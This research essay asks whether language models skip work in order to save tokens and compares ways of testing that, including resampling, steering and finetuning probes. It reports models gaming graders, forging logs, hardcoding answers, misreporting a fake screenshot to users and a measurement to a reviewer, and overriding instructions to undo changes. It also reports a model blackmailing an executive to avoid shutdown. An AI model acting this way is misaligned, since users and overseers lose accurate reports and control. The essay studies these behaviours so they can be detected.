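If the account is accurate, it favours one kind of saving over the other. Suppose 69 files remain and each takes 1,000 tokens to read, so a full review needs 69,000 tokens. A full review is worth 1, and a partial review, which takes 3,000 tokens, is worth 0.7. A model that cares only about delivering something before it runs out of tokens will settle for the partial review if it believes it has 40,000 left, because it expects the full one to break off unfinished and be worth nothing. If it believes it has 800,000 left, it will read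 every file.

A model that prefers to use fewer tokens behaves differently. Suppose it counts every thousand as a loss of 0.005:

full review: 1 − 0.005 × 69 = 0.655

partial review: 0.7 − 0.005 × 3 = 0.685

A model that counts each token as a loss does the partial review even with 800,000 tokens left, because extra room doesn't make that loss smaller. It would read every file only if it counted each thousand tokens as a loss of less than about 0.0045. According to Cognition, extra room was enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from taking shortcuts, so it was apparently rationing tokens to finish the job rather than trying to use as few as possible.

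Its note-taking suggests the same thing. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote summaries for its own later use, and wrote more of them when it had less room. Sometimes it spent more tokens on the summaries than on the problem. That makes no sense as a way to save tokens, but someone who expected to lose the earlier text might well do it.

The shortcuts could still be a reflex. A developer who ends training runs at a token limit, and gives no reward for unfinished work, might teach a model to wrap up whenever the remaining count looks low. The million-token window would stop that reflex too, by keeping the count high. The model is economizing for a purpose only if its behaviour depends on what happens when the tokens run out. If the prompt said that a fresh window would open automatically and no work would be lost, such a model should stop hurrying even at a low count.

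A model's budget could also be in days rather than tokens. In the replies to Cherny, one user said that after Claude learned of a deadline at work, it began putting tasks aside because only so many days were left. The user eventually told it to stop worrying about the deadline. Several users complained that Claude kept suggesting they stop for the day. One of them suspected hidden instructions from Anthropic to end long conversations, which would again mean that the provider was saving tokens. These are anecdotes, and the same sentence could come from a belief about a deadline, an instruction, or a phrase the model had picked up from people who work late.

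Anthropic's instruction of 16 April is a real case of a model being told its budget, but it limited only what Claude wrote between tool calls and in its final response. Claude could have opened all 80 files and still met the limit with a 100-word report. Yet the quality of its coding fell slightly, perhaps because a model does some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls. So a word limit can reduce the quality of the work without the model deciding to do less of it.

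### Wanting to use fewer tokens

Most people who accuse a model of saving tokens probably don't mean that it was afraid of running out. They mean that it could have carried on and preferred not to spend the tokens. Spelled out, this has four premises:

1. The model tracks, at least roughly, how many tokens its work uses.
2. It believes that the shortcut will use fewer than the full work.
3. It prefers using fewer tokens, other things being equal.
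4. It takes the shortcut because of that belief and that preference.

The first premise is plausible for some models. Sonnet 4.5 reacted to how much room it had left, and it also ran many commands at once early in a session and became more cautious near the limit. Cognition takes this to mean that training had made the model aware of how much text its commands would produce. Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. That doesn't count against the premise, because an inaccurate count can guide behaviour as well as an accurate one. The premise is more doubtful for GPT-4o, which may not have tracked how short its essay for Ma and Liu was. Claude Opus 4.6 writes in the note at the end of the audit that it can't tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply. This self-report proves little, but it hardly suggests that the model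 closely tracks how many tokens it uses.

The second premise is easy to accept in a case like Russell's, because reading 69 more files obviously takes more text than skipping them, and any model that can plan a review could work this out. The premise is less certain for other shortcuts. GPT-OSS-120B had to write extra text to forge its log of guesses, and a model that predicted the repairs in Vanik's sessions wouldn't have expected to save anything by editing blind.

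The third premise carries most of the weight. An instruction can supply the preference, and researchers sometimes write instructions with a similar effect. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, needed good and bad versions of the same model. They told one copy to be helpful, accurate and polite, and prompted the other to be less helpful and leave out critical information. The two copies had the same weights. For each token *y*ₜ of an answer to a prompt *x*, they then measured how far the two instructions disagreed:

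Δₜ = | log π_pos(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_neg(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) |

Suppose a model is writing a report on the 80 files and could now state that 69 are unread. If the next token of that statement has a probability of 0.6 under the helpful instruction and 0.03 under the other instruction, Δ is about 3.0. For a word like "the", if it is equally likely under both instructions, Δ is zero. Shen and colleagues use large differences to find the tokens that matter most to the quality of an answer.

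Their second instruction produces deliberate omissions, but the purpose they describe is to be unhelpful. A model could follow it without saving tokens, by leaving out the one fact the user needs and filling the page with pleasantries. An explicit instruction to save tokens might be "Use as few tokens as you can, and leave out any work that the user is unlikely to miss." A model that followed this instruction and skipped 69 files would meet the third premise for as long as the instruction lasted, although the goal would have come from whoever wrote the instruction. Russell's account doesn't suggest that anyone had given Claude Code such an instruction. Without one, a preference for saving tokens would have to come from training.

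Some remarks by models do sound like expressions of such a preference. A user in the same Hacker News discussion reported that Opus 4.6 had started writing things like "I've been burning too many tokens" and "this has taken too many turns". These are the most direct statements of the motive in any of the complaints. But "too many" implies a limit, so the remarks could equally express a belief about a budget. People who write software also often talk this way, and a model that learned from their text could repeat such phrases without this affecting when it stops.

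Other behaviour counts against a general preference for saving tokens. The researchers who set up the dashboard task saw models keep optimizing after a notice that the proposed change was closed and needed no further work, and override an explicit instruction to undo their changes. They report this sort of persistence in Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code.

The notice makes a good test because it removes the reason for working. If more work brings nothing, even a very slight preference for fewer tokens should make a model stop. A model that carries on either has no such preference in that situation, doesn't believe the notice, or wants something the notice didn't take away, such as to see the target met. It may also be working from habit, but then its habit is to do too much. This behavior makes "the model wants to save tokens" a poor description of these systems in general,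 though it doesn't show that the same models never try to save tokens. DeepSeek v4 Pro also left type errors unfixed in most of its runs on another task, and a preference for fewer tokens might affect only long or tedious jobs.

### When the model may have thought the job impossible

Even if the first three premises are true of a model, it might skip work for another reason. One of the more plausible is that it expects to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* describes a dispute over an Apple study in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 ended their answers early on puzzles. The Apple researchers treated this as a simple failure. A Spanish team argued that the models had learned to recognize when they could get no further, and to stop there.

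In the same article, Noam Brown of OpenAI says that a Stanford mathematics professor had for a year been sending him the same unsolved problem to try on each new model. The earlier models returned wrong answers. The latest, in July 2025, still couldn't solve it but recognized that it couldn't. Brown counts this as progress, and users would presumably agree, although such an answer is likely to be much shorter than a false proof. If we judged only by length, we might mistake a model's honesty about its limits for laziness.

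A model that stops because it judges a task hopeless may still be saving tokens. If success is impossible, the model loses nothing by stopping, but if tokens don't matter to it, it loses nothing by continuing either, so hopelessness alone doesn't explain why it stops. The explanation could be a learned habit of ending hopeless tasks, an instruction to finish promptly, or a slight preference for using fewer tokens. In the last case, the model would stop partly to save tokens, but it would have continued if it had seen a real chance of success. An experimenter could test for a stronger preference by making the task clearly possible while keeping it just as long. A model that stops only at hopeless tasks should then do the work, while one with a strong preference for saving tokens should still skip it.

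Hopelessness is a good explanation for Qwen's quitting, since the model couldn't complete the repair within the step limit. It is a worse explanation for a model that stops partway through a list of similar, easy items. In Russell's story, Claude Code opened 11 files without trouble, and nothing suggests that the twelfth was harder.

The two explanations could both be true, however, if the model underestimated how many tokens it had left, as Sonnet 4.5 did. A model that made a larger mistake of the same kind might conclude after 11 files that it couldn't read 80, and hurry to write a report while it still could. It would have given up on a job that it wrongly thought impossible, and it would have done so to save its last tokens for the report.

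## What each kind of test can show

A model would leave the same 69 files unread whether it miscounted its budget, habitually stopped early or preferred short runs. To choose between these explanations, we need evidence that would differ depending on which one is true. Researchers can count how often a model skips work, change what they tell it, read its reasoning, examine its internal activity, compare it with a model trained differently, or ask it.

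### Counting skipped work

A high rate of skipped work over many runs, like the one Smyth and colleagues measured, shows that a model tends to skip work under those conditions. A rate that stays high across different jobs and settings is good evidence of a learned disposition. But the rate is almost no help in judging choice, knowledge or purpose. In the dashboard task, DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated very rarely but apparently for a purpose, while Qwen quit most of its runs with 258 errors and may have done so by reflex.

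A rate can also reflect a setting instead of the model. As Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains, the effort setting controls more than how long Claude thinks. It also affects how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. A model at low effort may look lazy when it is doing about as much as the setting calls for. (The setting gives it no reason to claim that it read the other files.)

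A low rate of corner-cutting can also mislead. A model may do the full work only because it hasn't found the shortcut, or because the test lacks the conditions that trigger corner-cutting.

### Changing one fact at a time

Counterfactual tests are the main way to tell whether a model takes a shortcut for a purpose or by reflex. They have shown that some models' shortcuts depend on who will check the work and how. Gerson and Aditya, researchers in the AI safety training programme MATS, used such a test to measure how much a model will give up to avoid cheating.

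Gerson and Aditya had agents play tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a strong program. An agent gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. It could cheat by tampering with the game, or it could buy a hint that gave it the best next move. They varied the price of the hint, ran each model 20 times at each price, and recorded whether it bought a hint or cheated first.

As the point penalty for a hint rose, GPT-5, o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints and cheated more, in both cases roughly linearly. When a hint took 11 points off the score, they almost never used one, since a win would then score 10 − 11 = −1, the same as a loss. The researchers found the same pattern in chess.

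Two precautions make this more convincing. The researchers instructed each agent to study the game's code first, so that no model would cheat less because it hadn't seen how. Each agent also played a practice game that the researchers expected it to lose, so that it would know how strong the opponent was. Telling an agent that the game was hard didn't always have the same effect as letting it try and fail. A sentence in a prompt may therefore be a weak way to give a model a belief, and a test that relies on such a sentence can fail to detect a real purpose.

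A test can also miss a purpose by varying something irrelevant to that purpose. OpenAI's smaller models o3-mini and GPT-OSS often bought the hint even at 11 points, and Gerson and Aditya see no sign of rational decision-making in this. But a model whose goal was to win honestly, whatever the score, would also buy it. GPT-OSS-120B did adapt its behaviour in other experiments, tailoring its shortcuts to what a grader would look at.

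False positives arise when the added sentence does more than change one fact. It may work as a cue, as an instruction or as a sign that the model is being tested. We can estimate how much this weakens a result. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model skips files to save tokens and that it skips them by reflex. We tell it that tokens are free, and it reads many more files. Say this result has a probability of 0.8 if the model was economizing for a purpose, and 0.3 if it was acting by reflex, since the sentence might happen to set off more thorough work. Then the probability that it was economizing is

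0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If the model had kept skipping files, the probability would have fallen to 0.10 / 0.45, or about 0.22. So one test of this quality should shift our opinion noticeably in either direction but not settle the question.

The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that the model read "tokens are free" as an instruction to be thorough and followed it. If the result also has a probability of 0.8 under that explanation, and we start with equal confidence in all three, the probability of economizing rises only from 0.33 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.8), or about 0.42. Running the same test a thousand times would measure very precisely how much the sentence changes the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't help much, because two of the explanations predict the same change.

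### Reading the chain of thought

An episode-level choice or a knowing omission is easiest to see in a model's reasoning. For example, DeepSeek v4 Pro compared a safe and an aggressive version of its chart program in its reasoning and picked the aggressive one.

However, models often make false reports without writing down a plan to deceive. The researchers who set up the dashboard task found this in five kinds of job and across many models. The reasoning before a misleading report was often no more than "Let me summarize what I've done." In one job, a user asked for a dark colour scheme for a web application and a screenshot of the result, but the machine had no browser for taking one. DeepSeek v4 Pro substituted a placeholder image and, in 22 of 175 runs, didn't mention this in its final message. In one of those runs, it wrote in its reasoning that reviewers would see that the image wasn't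 real, then told the user that the usual screenshot command had produced the image. The reasoning shows that the model had noticed the screenshot was missing, but not that it decided to hide this.

In the overloaded-machine run, the researchers found one exception among 691 replies to an automated reviewer. The model first wrote that it should admit it had no clean measurement. It then noted that the reviewer couldn't check, and replied that the time was well under the target "on a stable host". The researchers suspect that the model may have reasoned the same way in some of the other replies without writing it down. If so, someone who looks only for written plans will miss most of the deliberate misreporting.

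Reading can also produce false positives, because a model may write down a reason that has no effect on what it does. Researchers check for this by resampling, which means removing a sentence and letting the model continue without it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to find out which sentences matter in a model's reasoning, and found that planning and expressions of uncertainty mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, extended the method to cases where a model repeats a thought after losing it. Imagine that Claude Code had written "Reading the rest would use too many tokens" after the eleventh file. Testing that sentence would involve these steps:

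1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and count how often it ends the job early.
2. Go back to just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times from there, writing something new in its place.
3. Discard any continuation in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one. A program judges this by turning both sentences into lists of numbers and comparing them.
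4. Look for the same thought later in the remaining continuations. Wherever it returns, cut the text at that point and resample again until it stays away.
5. Compare how often the model ends the job early with the thought and without it.

The number of removals needed in step 4 shows how persistent the thought is. For step 5, Macar and colleagues use a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

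importance = D_KL[ p(outcome | thought absent) ‖ p(outcome | thought present) ]

The divergence is zero if removing the thought changes nothing. If the model ended the job early in 74% of continuations with the thought and 69% without it, the divergence would be about 0.006.

They applied this to four reasoning models playing an email assistant that is about to be shut down and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. In the runs they studied, the models resorted to blackmail, and some of their reasoning sounded like a clear statement of motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them produced a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues don't claim that this rules out self-preservation, since a motive inside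 the model might not depend on the sentence that expresses it.

The same doubt applies to statements about wanting to succeed. In the prime-number task, DeepSeek v4 Pro would decide to submit an honest solution and then write something like "Wait, I just want to pass." Researchers resampled five such sentences. The model hardcoded the wrong answer about 5 percentage points more often with the sentence in place, but the 95% interval ran from −1 to 11, so the sentences may have had no effect. Without them, the model often came to the same decision after rereading the script that recorded its score and noting that a single failure would mean a reward of zero. A desire to pass could have produced both the original sentences and these remarks about the reward.

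Resampling can also badly understate the influence of a belief. In the dashboard run, the researchers removed a sentence in which the model noted that nothing would stop it from submitting altered charts. Cheating fell from 53 of 82 continuations to 40 of 77, a drop small enough to be chance. Yet cheating had disappeared when the model saw a notice that the test was working again. The model had made the same observation about altered charts several times earlier in the run, and those sentences remained in the text.

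Replacing a sentence with one written by hand is even less reliable. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts and ethical objections into the blackmail reasoning, and these had almost no effect. The model tended to ignore or overwrite text that didn't fit its line of thought. When they instead used sentences with a similar meaning from the model's own continuations, blackmail fell much further, in some cases to zero.

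A motive may affect a model's reasoning without any sentence stating it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied its reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The model used the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Pressure to be brief could affect a file review in the same way, making the model slightly less likely at each step to write "let me check the next one", without any sentence showing a decision to save tokens.

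Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't let outsiders restart the reasoning in the middle. Gerson and Aditya got around this by resampling whole actions, such as a command and its result. They found that o3 was more likely to cheat at tic-tac-toe after trying to read its opponent's code, even though the attempt failed and gave it no information. To study skipped files, an experimenter could restart a run just before and just after the model opens the eleventh one. This would show where the run became more likely to end early, but not what the model was thinking at that point.

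### Reading and changing internal activity

Suppose researchers train a probe on Claude Code's internal activity, and just before the closing report it correctly outputs 69 as the number of unread files. As with the Othello board, the probe may be computing the number from traces of earlier text that the model isn't using. Or it may only be measuring the length of the run, if most runs with many unread files were short.

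Steering adds an intervention. Researchers find the pattern of activity *v* that goes with a concept, then add it to the model's activity *h* while it works:

h → h + αv

where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the pattern. If suppressing a pattern for "unread files" makes false reports more frequent, and strengthening it sends the model back to the files, then the information affects what the model does. Suppression is the more informative half, since a pattern can have an effect at an artificially high strength that it doesn't have at its usual one.

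Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic combined probes and steering in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To find one pattern per emotion, they recorded the model's activity while it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also took out the main directions in which activity varies on neutral text, to remove patterns unrelated to emotion.

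They then checked that the patterns respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level. To test whether the patterns also affect behaviour, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned its choices into a score for each activity. The "blissful" pattern tended to be strong for activities the model preferred, and the "hostile" pattern for those it avoided. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a pattern's strength and the model's preferences closely predicted the effect of steering with that pattern (r = 0.85).

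The pattern for "desperate" bears most directly on shortcuts. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a task in which Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked when Claude considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and subsided once the trick had worked. On a set of similar tasks, steering with "desperate" increased such cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Suppressing "calm" also led to cheating, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." But when steering with "desperate" increased cheating, the model's reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical. This is good evidence that a state inside a model can push it towards a shortcut without showing in the text.

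Anthropic also shows the "desperate" pattern becoming active late in a coding session, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 notices how much of its token budget it has used. Cognition reported that the same model hurried its work when it believed it was running out of context. Together, the findings suggest that a shrinking budget could produce something like desperation, which could then lead the model to take a shortcut. But the coding session is a single example, and Anthropic doesn't say that Claude took a shortcut in it.

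Even if that route is real, it is a cause of skipped work and needn't be a goal, just as tiredness makes people skip work without being what they're aiming for. To show that a model was saving tokens on purpose, researchers would have to find and alter its representation of what the shortcut saves. Sofroniew and colleagues also say explicitly that the study doesn't show that the model feels anything.

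Steering can also produce false positives, because changing a model's activity can disrupt it in ways unrelated to the concept being tested. When Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Opus 4.8 related to being tested, it also suppressed some meaningless patterns for comparison. Suppressing one of these reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as suppressing the test-related patterns did. The unpublished evidence that Opus 4.8 was aware of its shortcuts would need the same kind of comparison. False negatives are just as easy to get, since researchers may look in the wrong layer of the network or suppress only one copy of information that the model stores in several places.

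### Comparing models with different training

The most direct way to find out whether a length penalty taught a model to skip files is to train two copies that differ only in the penalty. If both skip equally often, the penalty isn't the cause. If the penalized copy skips more, the penalty produced a learned disposition, though it might have done so indirectly, for instance by shortening the reasoning in which the model keeps track of its files. Only someone who can repeat the training can run this comparison.

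Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a method for models that are already trained. They train a model a little further on blatant examples of some bad behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the tendency should pick the behaviour up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this as

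R = score with a share *p* of the weights trainable / score with all of them trainable

where the score says how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards.

In one test case, they trained a "lazy" version of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to stop after roughly 25% to 60% of a list when its instructions said that nobody would review the answer, and to finish the list otherwise. A control model always finished. Ten standard techniques for exposing hidden behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, failed to distinguish the two models. The new method distinguished them, most clearly when 10% to 50% of the weights were trainable.

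Kane and colleagues also applied it to a tendency that nobody had planted. Another group had searched many prompts and found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search hadn't found.

The method is still a poor basis for accusing a particular model of laziness. With 5% of the weights trainable, even the lazy model struggled to learn laziness, perhaps because the laziness examples were lists while those for the other behaviours were prose. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a tendency or finds one that isn't there. The method also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, so it can't identify a motive even when it detects a disposition.

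Their lazy model also shows how counterfactual tests can mislead. The researchers trained it on examples of skipping work when the prompt says that nobody will check and doing the work when the prompt says that somebody will, using eight phrasings for each condition. It behaves as a model would if it were trying to get away with something, but it needn't have any belief about being caught.

Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by training copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader. Their method can still fail to detect a purpose if the extra training doesn't change what the model believes while it is working on a task.

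### Asking the model

Models will readily explain why they cut corners, but their explanations may not be true. techtrenches.dev's *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* quotes an entry in Claude Code's public list of issues, in which Claude says that its "default mode always wins because it requires less cognitive effort". The quotation doesn't include the question that prompted it, and people often explain their own shortcuts this way, so a model could have learned to give this explanation whether or not it is true. It is also unclear what "cognitive effort" would be for a language model. The computation behind each token is roughly fixed, so less effort would presumably mean fewer tokens, which Claude doesn't mention.

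The same article describes Claude Opus 4.6 breaking a user's rules about how to write code. When the user asked why, Claude quoted all three rules and admitted a "direct violation of instructions". This answer shows only that Claude could find the rules when asked, not that it had known them and chosen not to follow them, as the user concluded.

Google's AI gave a different explanation in New Atlas' *Google AI turns on its maker in a brutally candid interview*. Asked why it kept returning short summaries when the interviewer requested ten paragraphs, it said that "brevity and safety filters" override the user's request, and that its formatting rules cause what looks like laziness. Some of this could be true. A developer's instruction to be brief, like the one Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026, is part of the text a model receives, so the model could report it accurately. But the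 system also described how its internal weights rank one rule above another, and it had no obvious way to get that information. When the interviewer suggested that it was built for short attention spans and that its longer thinking did nothing, it called this a "highly accurate critique" and supplied arguments for it. Because its explanation changed to suit the interviewer, it is weak evidence about why the summaries were short.

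Experiments give more general reasons to doubt models' explanations of their own reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of addition, but its internal activity showed a different method. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, using the same CV with different names. In such reasoning, models almost never mention ethnicity or gender, and instead give reasons such as the candidate being overqualified. The name affected how often sentences giving such reasons appeared, and on average these sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and white male candidates. If asked why it had rejected someone, the model could truthfully answer "overqualified" and still leave out that the name had influenced that judgment.

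Models also deny things they have just acknowledged in their reasoning. After GPT-OSS-120B played the guessing game, researchers asked it whether the task was fully complete and correct. In 62% of cases, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it wasn't, but it told the user so in only 15%. Training can also suppress confessions, and Kane and colleagues tested seven models that another group had deliberately trained not to confess. A denial is therefore no better evidence than a confession.

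A confession is still useful as a source of predictions. If Claude uses its default method because it takes less effort, making the careful method shorter than the default should make Claude switch to it. If Google's AI is brief because of a formatting rule, removing the rule should make it write ten paragraphs.

### What no set of behavioural tests can settle

A sceptic can accept the results of every behavioural test and still deny that a model acts for a purpose. The same results could come from a machine Ned Block imagined, which looks up each reply in a giant table of conversations. Its builders could include an entry for every prompt in an experiment, so that it would read all 80 files when told that tokens are free, and only the odd-numbered files when told that a check covers only those. It could pass any finite list of tests this way without representing tokens, files or checks.

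The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of just 100 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. A real model must therefore use procedures that work across many cases, and representing what each action leads to is plausibly one of them.

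This is a good reply to the sceptic who imagines a complete table, but it is less effective against the more modest suggestion that the model has a few dozen reflexes which happen to cover the situations researchers think of. Kane and colleagues built such a reflex with a few thousand examples. Testing unusual combinations of facts helps here, because a set of reflexes has to grow with the number of combinations, and ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 of them. A model that responds correctly to combinations it is very unlikely to have seen is probably working out the consequences. Only evidence about its internal workings could show this directly. On the functional reading, that evidence has to settle the question, because Block's machine and a model that acts for a purpose differ only internally.

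### A direct test of token saving

A test of token saving has to vary the number of tokens a job takes separately from its difficulty, because long jobs are often hard too. An experimenter could set up folders of 80 files in which each file is either short (100 tokens) or long (2,000 tokens, mostly routine records). Each file would contain a fault that is either obvious, such as a missing date, or subtle, such as a fee charged twice under different names. The longest folder would contain 160,000 tokens. If the model had a window of a million tokens and the instructions made this clear, it would have no need to save tokens to avoid running out.

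Half the runs would also give the model reason to believe that tokens are free. The sentence "tokens are free" is a bad choice, since training may have linked it with requests for thorough work. A less familiar wording might be that the machine is rented until midnight, would otherwise sit idle and keeps no record of use. The experimenter should try several such wordings and ask separate copies of the model what they take each one to mean. Developers, and researchers who can retrain a model, could instead follow Højmark and colleagues and train two copies on conflicting accounts of what tokens cost.

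Gerson and Aditya's precautions are worth copying. The model should open a few files before the job starts, so that it learns from experience how long and how hard they are. It should also have an honest way to stop early, such as a partial report that the user will accept, because otherwise the test measures willingness to lie along with willingness to save. The explanations then make different predictions:

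| Explanation | Long files instead of short | Subtle faults instead of obvious | Tokens free |
|---|---|---|---|
| It saves tokens because they cost something | Skips more | Little change | Skips fewer long files |
| It prefers short runs whatever tokens cost | Skips more | Little change | Little change |
| It avoids difficult work | Little change | Skips more | Little change |
| It stops after about a dozen files by reflex | Little change | Little change | Little change |
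| It takes the remark about tokens as a request to be thorough | Depends on why it skips | Depends on why it skips | Skips fewer files of both lengths |

Varying both file length and token price helps to separate saving tokens from following instructions. Suppose telling the model that tokens are free reduces the share of skipped files from 60% to 15% in folders of long files, and from 20% to 15% in folders of short ones. The first drop is 40 points larger than the second, as we would expect if the model was skipping files to save tokens, because long files use more of them. If the shares fell from 60% to 30% and from 50% to 20%, the drops would be equal, and the model probably took the remark as a request for care. With 100 runs in each of the four groups, the 95% interval around the difference between the drops would extend at most about 20 points either way, so the experiment could detect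 a strong preference for saving tokens but might miss a weak one.

A model that prefers short runs regardless of the consequences is harder to distinguish from one with a reflex to stop when files are long. To separate them, the experimenter could make skipping a file use more tokens than reading it. For example, the software might accept a report only if it contains a 2,000-token statement for each unopened file. A model that prefers short runs should then open a 100-token file to avoid writing the statement. One with a reflex to stop would leave the file closed and use more tokens, like the chicks that chased their food bowl.

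None of this would show whether the model compared its options during the run or knew that the unread files were part of the job. The table lists the kinds of evidence that could, if researchers have ruled out the false positives for each kind.

| Evidence | Learned disposition | Episode-level choice | Knowing omission | Saving tokens on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of skipped work | Yes, if stable across jobs and settings | No | No | No |
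| Counterfactual tests | No, since a purpose can give the same result | No, since a learned rule can give the same result | Partly, if behaviour depends on whether the gap would show | Yes, if cost, difficulty and price vary separately |
| Chain of thought, with resampling | No | Yes, if removing a written comparison changes the outcome | Yes, if the model writes that required work is undone | Partly, since the motive may go unwritten |
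| Probes, with steering | No | Partly, if altering a represented option changes the choice | Yes, if altering "undone" changes the work or the report | Yes, if altering the represented saving changes the skipping |
| Differently trained models | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the copies differ only in what they believe about tokens |
| The model's own explanation | No | Only as a lead | Only that it can find the gap when asked | Only as a lead |
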